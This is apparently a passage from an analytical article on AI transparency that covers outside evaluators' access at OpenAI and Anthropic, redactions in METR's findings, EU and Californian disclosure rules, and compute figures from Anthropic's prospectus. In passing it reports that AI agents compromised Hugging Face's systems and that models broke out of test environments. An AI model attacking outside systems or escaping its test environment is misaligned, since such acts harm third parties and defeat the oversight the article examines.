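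Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

Incomplete disclosure can affect what outside investigators report. After agents running on OpenAI's models compromised the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. In September, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the nonprofits' access to any information.

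METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted and edited the report. A contract that limits redactions would not remove this pressure.

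### What evaluators see at Anthropic

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in this tier.
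- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions.
- The third tier, which METR uses, adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second.

In the upper two tiers, evaluators can publicly object to a redaction as long as they do not reveal what it covers. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices.

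METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR also cannot share the team's work with METR staff on other Anthropic projects.

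This is a reasonable default for the number of layers, which evaluators rarely need. It is more worrying for a design that might hide a model's reasoning, because evaluators may not know to ask about it.

Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it wants to account for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that some of the information could help malicious actors, while some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Treating compute as a commercial secret is more candid than calling it a safety risk.

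### METR's findings and Anthropic's redactions

In November, METR published the results of a separate project at Anthropic. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development.

Researchers found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The public thus learned something important about Anthropic's training compute without seeing any compute figures.

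METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

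Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his explanation that describing exactly what drives the speedup would be "commercially sensitive" and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason resembles Bostrom's argument about the leader's margin and is fairly strong for methods that make research more efficient. But, as with GPT-4, it is hard to separate from the commercial one.

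METR also compared two versions of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

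METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

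This is the best evidence so far that confidential access is worth having. Readers of the public report alone could not have known that Anthropic was less sure in private. METR had also disagreed with the company publicly before. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

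METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Other evaluators have closer financial ties to AI companies. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

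Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company also says pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. Companies pay their own financial auditors too, but those auditors work to established standards and answer to a regulator.

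A developer can also decline an evaluation. In September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary agreements. Tech Policy Press doubts the center's independence because the center describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

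Some laws will reduce developers' freedom to withhold information. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), from January 2028 Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who co-wrote OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. In its auditing framework, AVERI argues that auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information to be credible.

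### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU's code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers most of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. A company that signs the code's transparency chapter agrees to fill it in for each general-purpose model and keep it up to date. The form asks for:

- the architecture, the main design choices and the number of parameters;
- the stages of training and the reasons for the main decisions;
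- the types of training data, where they came from, how much there was, and how the developer selected and cleaned them;
- the training time, compute and energy use, with the methods used to measure them.

Companies that have not signed the code must still document this kind of information under the AI Act, although some open-source models are exempt.

Providers send the completed form only if the AI Office requests it, for itself or for a national authority. The Office must need the information to do its job, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. The AI Act also entitles companies that build products on a model to some of the information, including the architecture and parameter count, but providers can invoke trade secrets when they answer. The code encourages providers to consider publishing parts of the form but does not require them to. The only document providers have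 to publish is the summary of training content, which has no fields for architecture or compute.

Regulators can use the form to check that a developer's figures are consistent. If a company declared 10²⁴ FLOP for an ordinary transformer with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the AI Office could apply the rule of 6, get 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and ask about the difference. A developer that falsified all three figures consistently would pass this test, so the AI Office would need training logs or an independent evaluation to catch it.

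In the first known requests, in late August, the AI Office asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they tested models for cybersecurity risks, what stopped the models from taking unsanctioned actions, and how the companies responded when a model escaped, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments in July. The AI Office's other requests that month included some to companies that had published no summary of their training data.

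The AI Office may also have asked for documentation forms, but outsiders would not necessarily know. Confidential disclosure makes it hard to judge both the regulator and the company, because outsiders cannot see whether officials asked good questions or accepted poor answers.

The US government has also kept its own rules secret. In August the White House discussed a voluntary framework with leading developers, who would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. It did not publish the testing criteria. Fortune (2026) quotes one critic's complaint about "secret, voluntary rules", and groups from both left and right asked for the framework's release. The risk that developers could prepare models for a test's exact questions does not justify hiding the whole framework.

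### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, on the same day as the state's training-data law, and relies more on publication than the EU's form does. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

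When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that states the model's intended uses, any restrictions, a summary of their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. They send California's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and must also report serious safety incidents to that office.

A developer can redact what it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The state can then check whether a redaction was justified. But readers have no procedure for challenging a redaction, and a company can cite trade secrets even when the information is relevant to safety.

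These redactions have little to do with architecture, data or compute, because SB 53 does not require companies to disclose those details. However, a company that reports on a model as a "frontier model" under SB 53 implies that training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Readers still cannot tell whether the total was just over 10²⁶ or closer to 10²⁷.

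### What Anthropic told investors

Investors have received better figures for computing than any regulator has made public, though only for the company as a whole. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* analyses the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026:

| Billions of dollars | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending on compute | 2.33 | 8.95 |
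| Part spent on serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Part spent on training, research and internal use (Tom's Hardware's estimate) | At least 1.20 | At least 5.93 |
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |

Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, compared with at most 44 percent a year earlier. The prospectus also names the company's suppliers. Contracts with stated or estimated values total roughly $800 billion, including about $161 billion in rent to Broadcom for equipment based on Google's chips.

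Anyone can read and quote a public prospectus, and securities law makes a company liable for false or misleading statements in it that matter to investors. These totals are therefore more reliable than a leak. They also help outsiders estimate compute from spending, which is difficult when they do not know how much of the money goes on serving customers.

$5.93 billion would rent about 3 billion H100-hours at $2 an hour. At 30 percent utilisation, these would perform about 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 150 times the estimate for GPT-4. This figure is rough because Anthropic mostly uses other chips at other prices. It also includes every training run, failed experiment and internal use of Claude in those six months, and one model could account for a twentieth of the total or half of it.

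In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. It gives no figures for training individual models or percentages for each type of chip. It also left some financial figures blank, including its total commitments and third-quarter revenue. Companies normally fill in such blanks before they sell the shares.

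Investors mainly need to know whether Anthropic can pay for its chips, so these omissions may not hurt them much. But they have reason to ask how a developer acquired its training data, because a company that used pirated books could face a settlement like the one in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

OpenAI has made no comparable disclosure. It announced its confidential filing in June 2026 only because it expected a leak. In CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, the company says a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Sam Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026. Regulators can already read the filing, but OpenAI doesn't have to make it public until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

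### Private disclosure as a substitute for publication

Much of the case for secrecy does not apply to telling a few people in confidence. An evaluator can examine a new training method without giving it to every rival, and a regulator can check a developer's filters for hazardous text without showing anyone how to restore what they removed. But the recipient needs good security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets would be a more attractive target.

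Confidential disclosure also protects a developer from lawsuits almost as well as disclosing nothing. Authors cannot sue over the use of their books in training if only the developer and METR or the AI Office know about it. For rightsholders, private disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for public information about training data, even if it helps with safety.

Scientists gain little from private disclosure either, because they can't repeat an experiment from an evaluator's conclusion. Most of the research on OLMo was possible only because Ai2 had released the data to everyone. Evaluators could still provide part of the benefit of public disclosure. With access to the training data, they could search it for test questions and publish the percentage that appear in it. They could also check a declared compute figure against the training logs. Neither check would rely on the developer's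 word or reveal its training recipe to rivals.

Some recipients lack the skill or equipment to test a model themselves. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, it asked outside experts to review its methods and evidence rather than run the tests themselves. OpenAI says few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. The reviewers found gaps that mattered to the decision on whether to release the model, and OpenAI addressed them. But experts who only review a company's tests may miss dangers the company did not test for.

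Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers and detailed rules to enforce, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI has no equivalent rules, because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends largely on judgement, and Cotra thinks the field cannot develop standards if it has to rely on judgements whose evidence it can't see.

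METR's November assessment supports this concern. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they couldn't examine it. Publishing all of it could have helped competitors speed up, as McCandlish feared. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting a second, independent team examine the same evidence and publish its conclusion, or by releasing the redacted material once rivals could no longer gain much from it.
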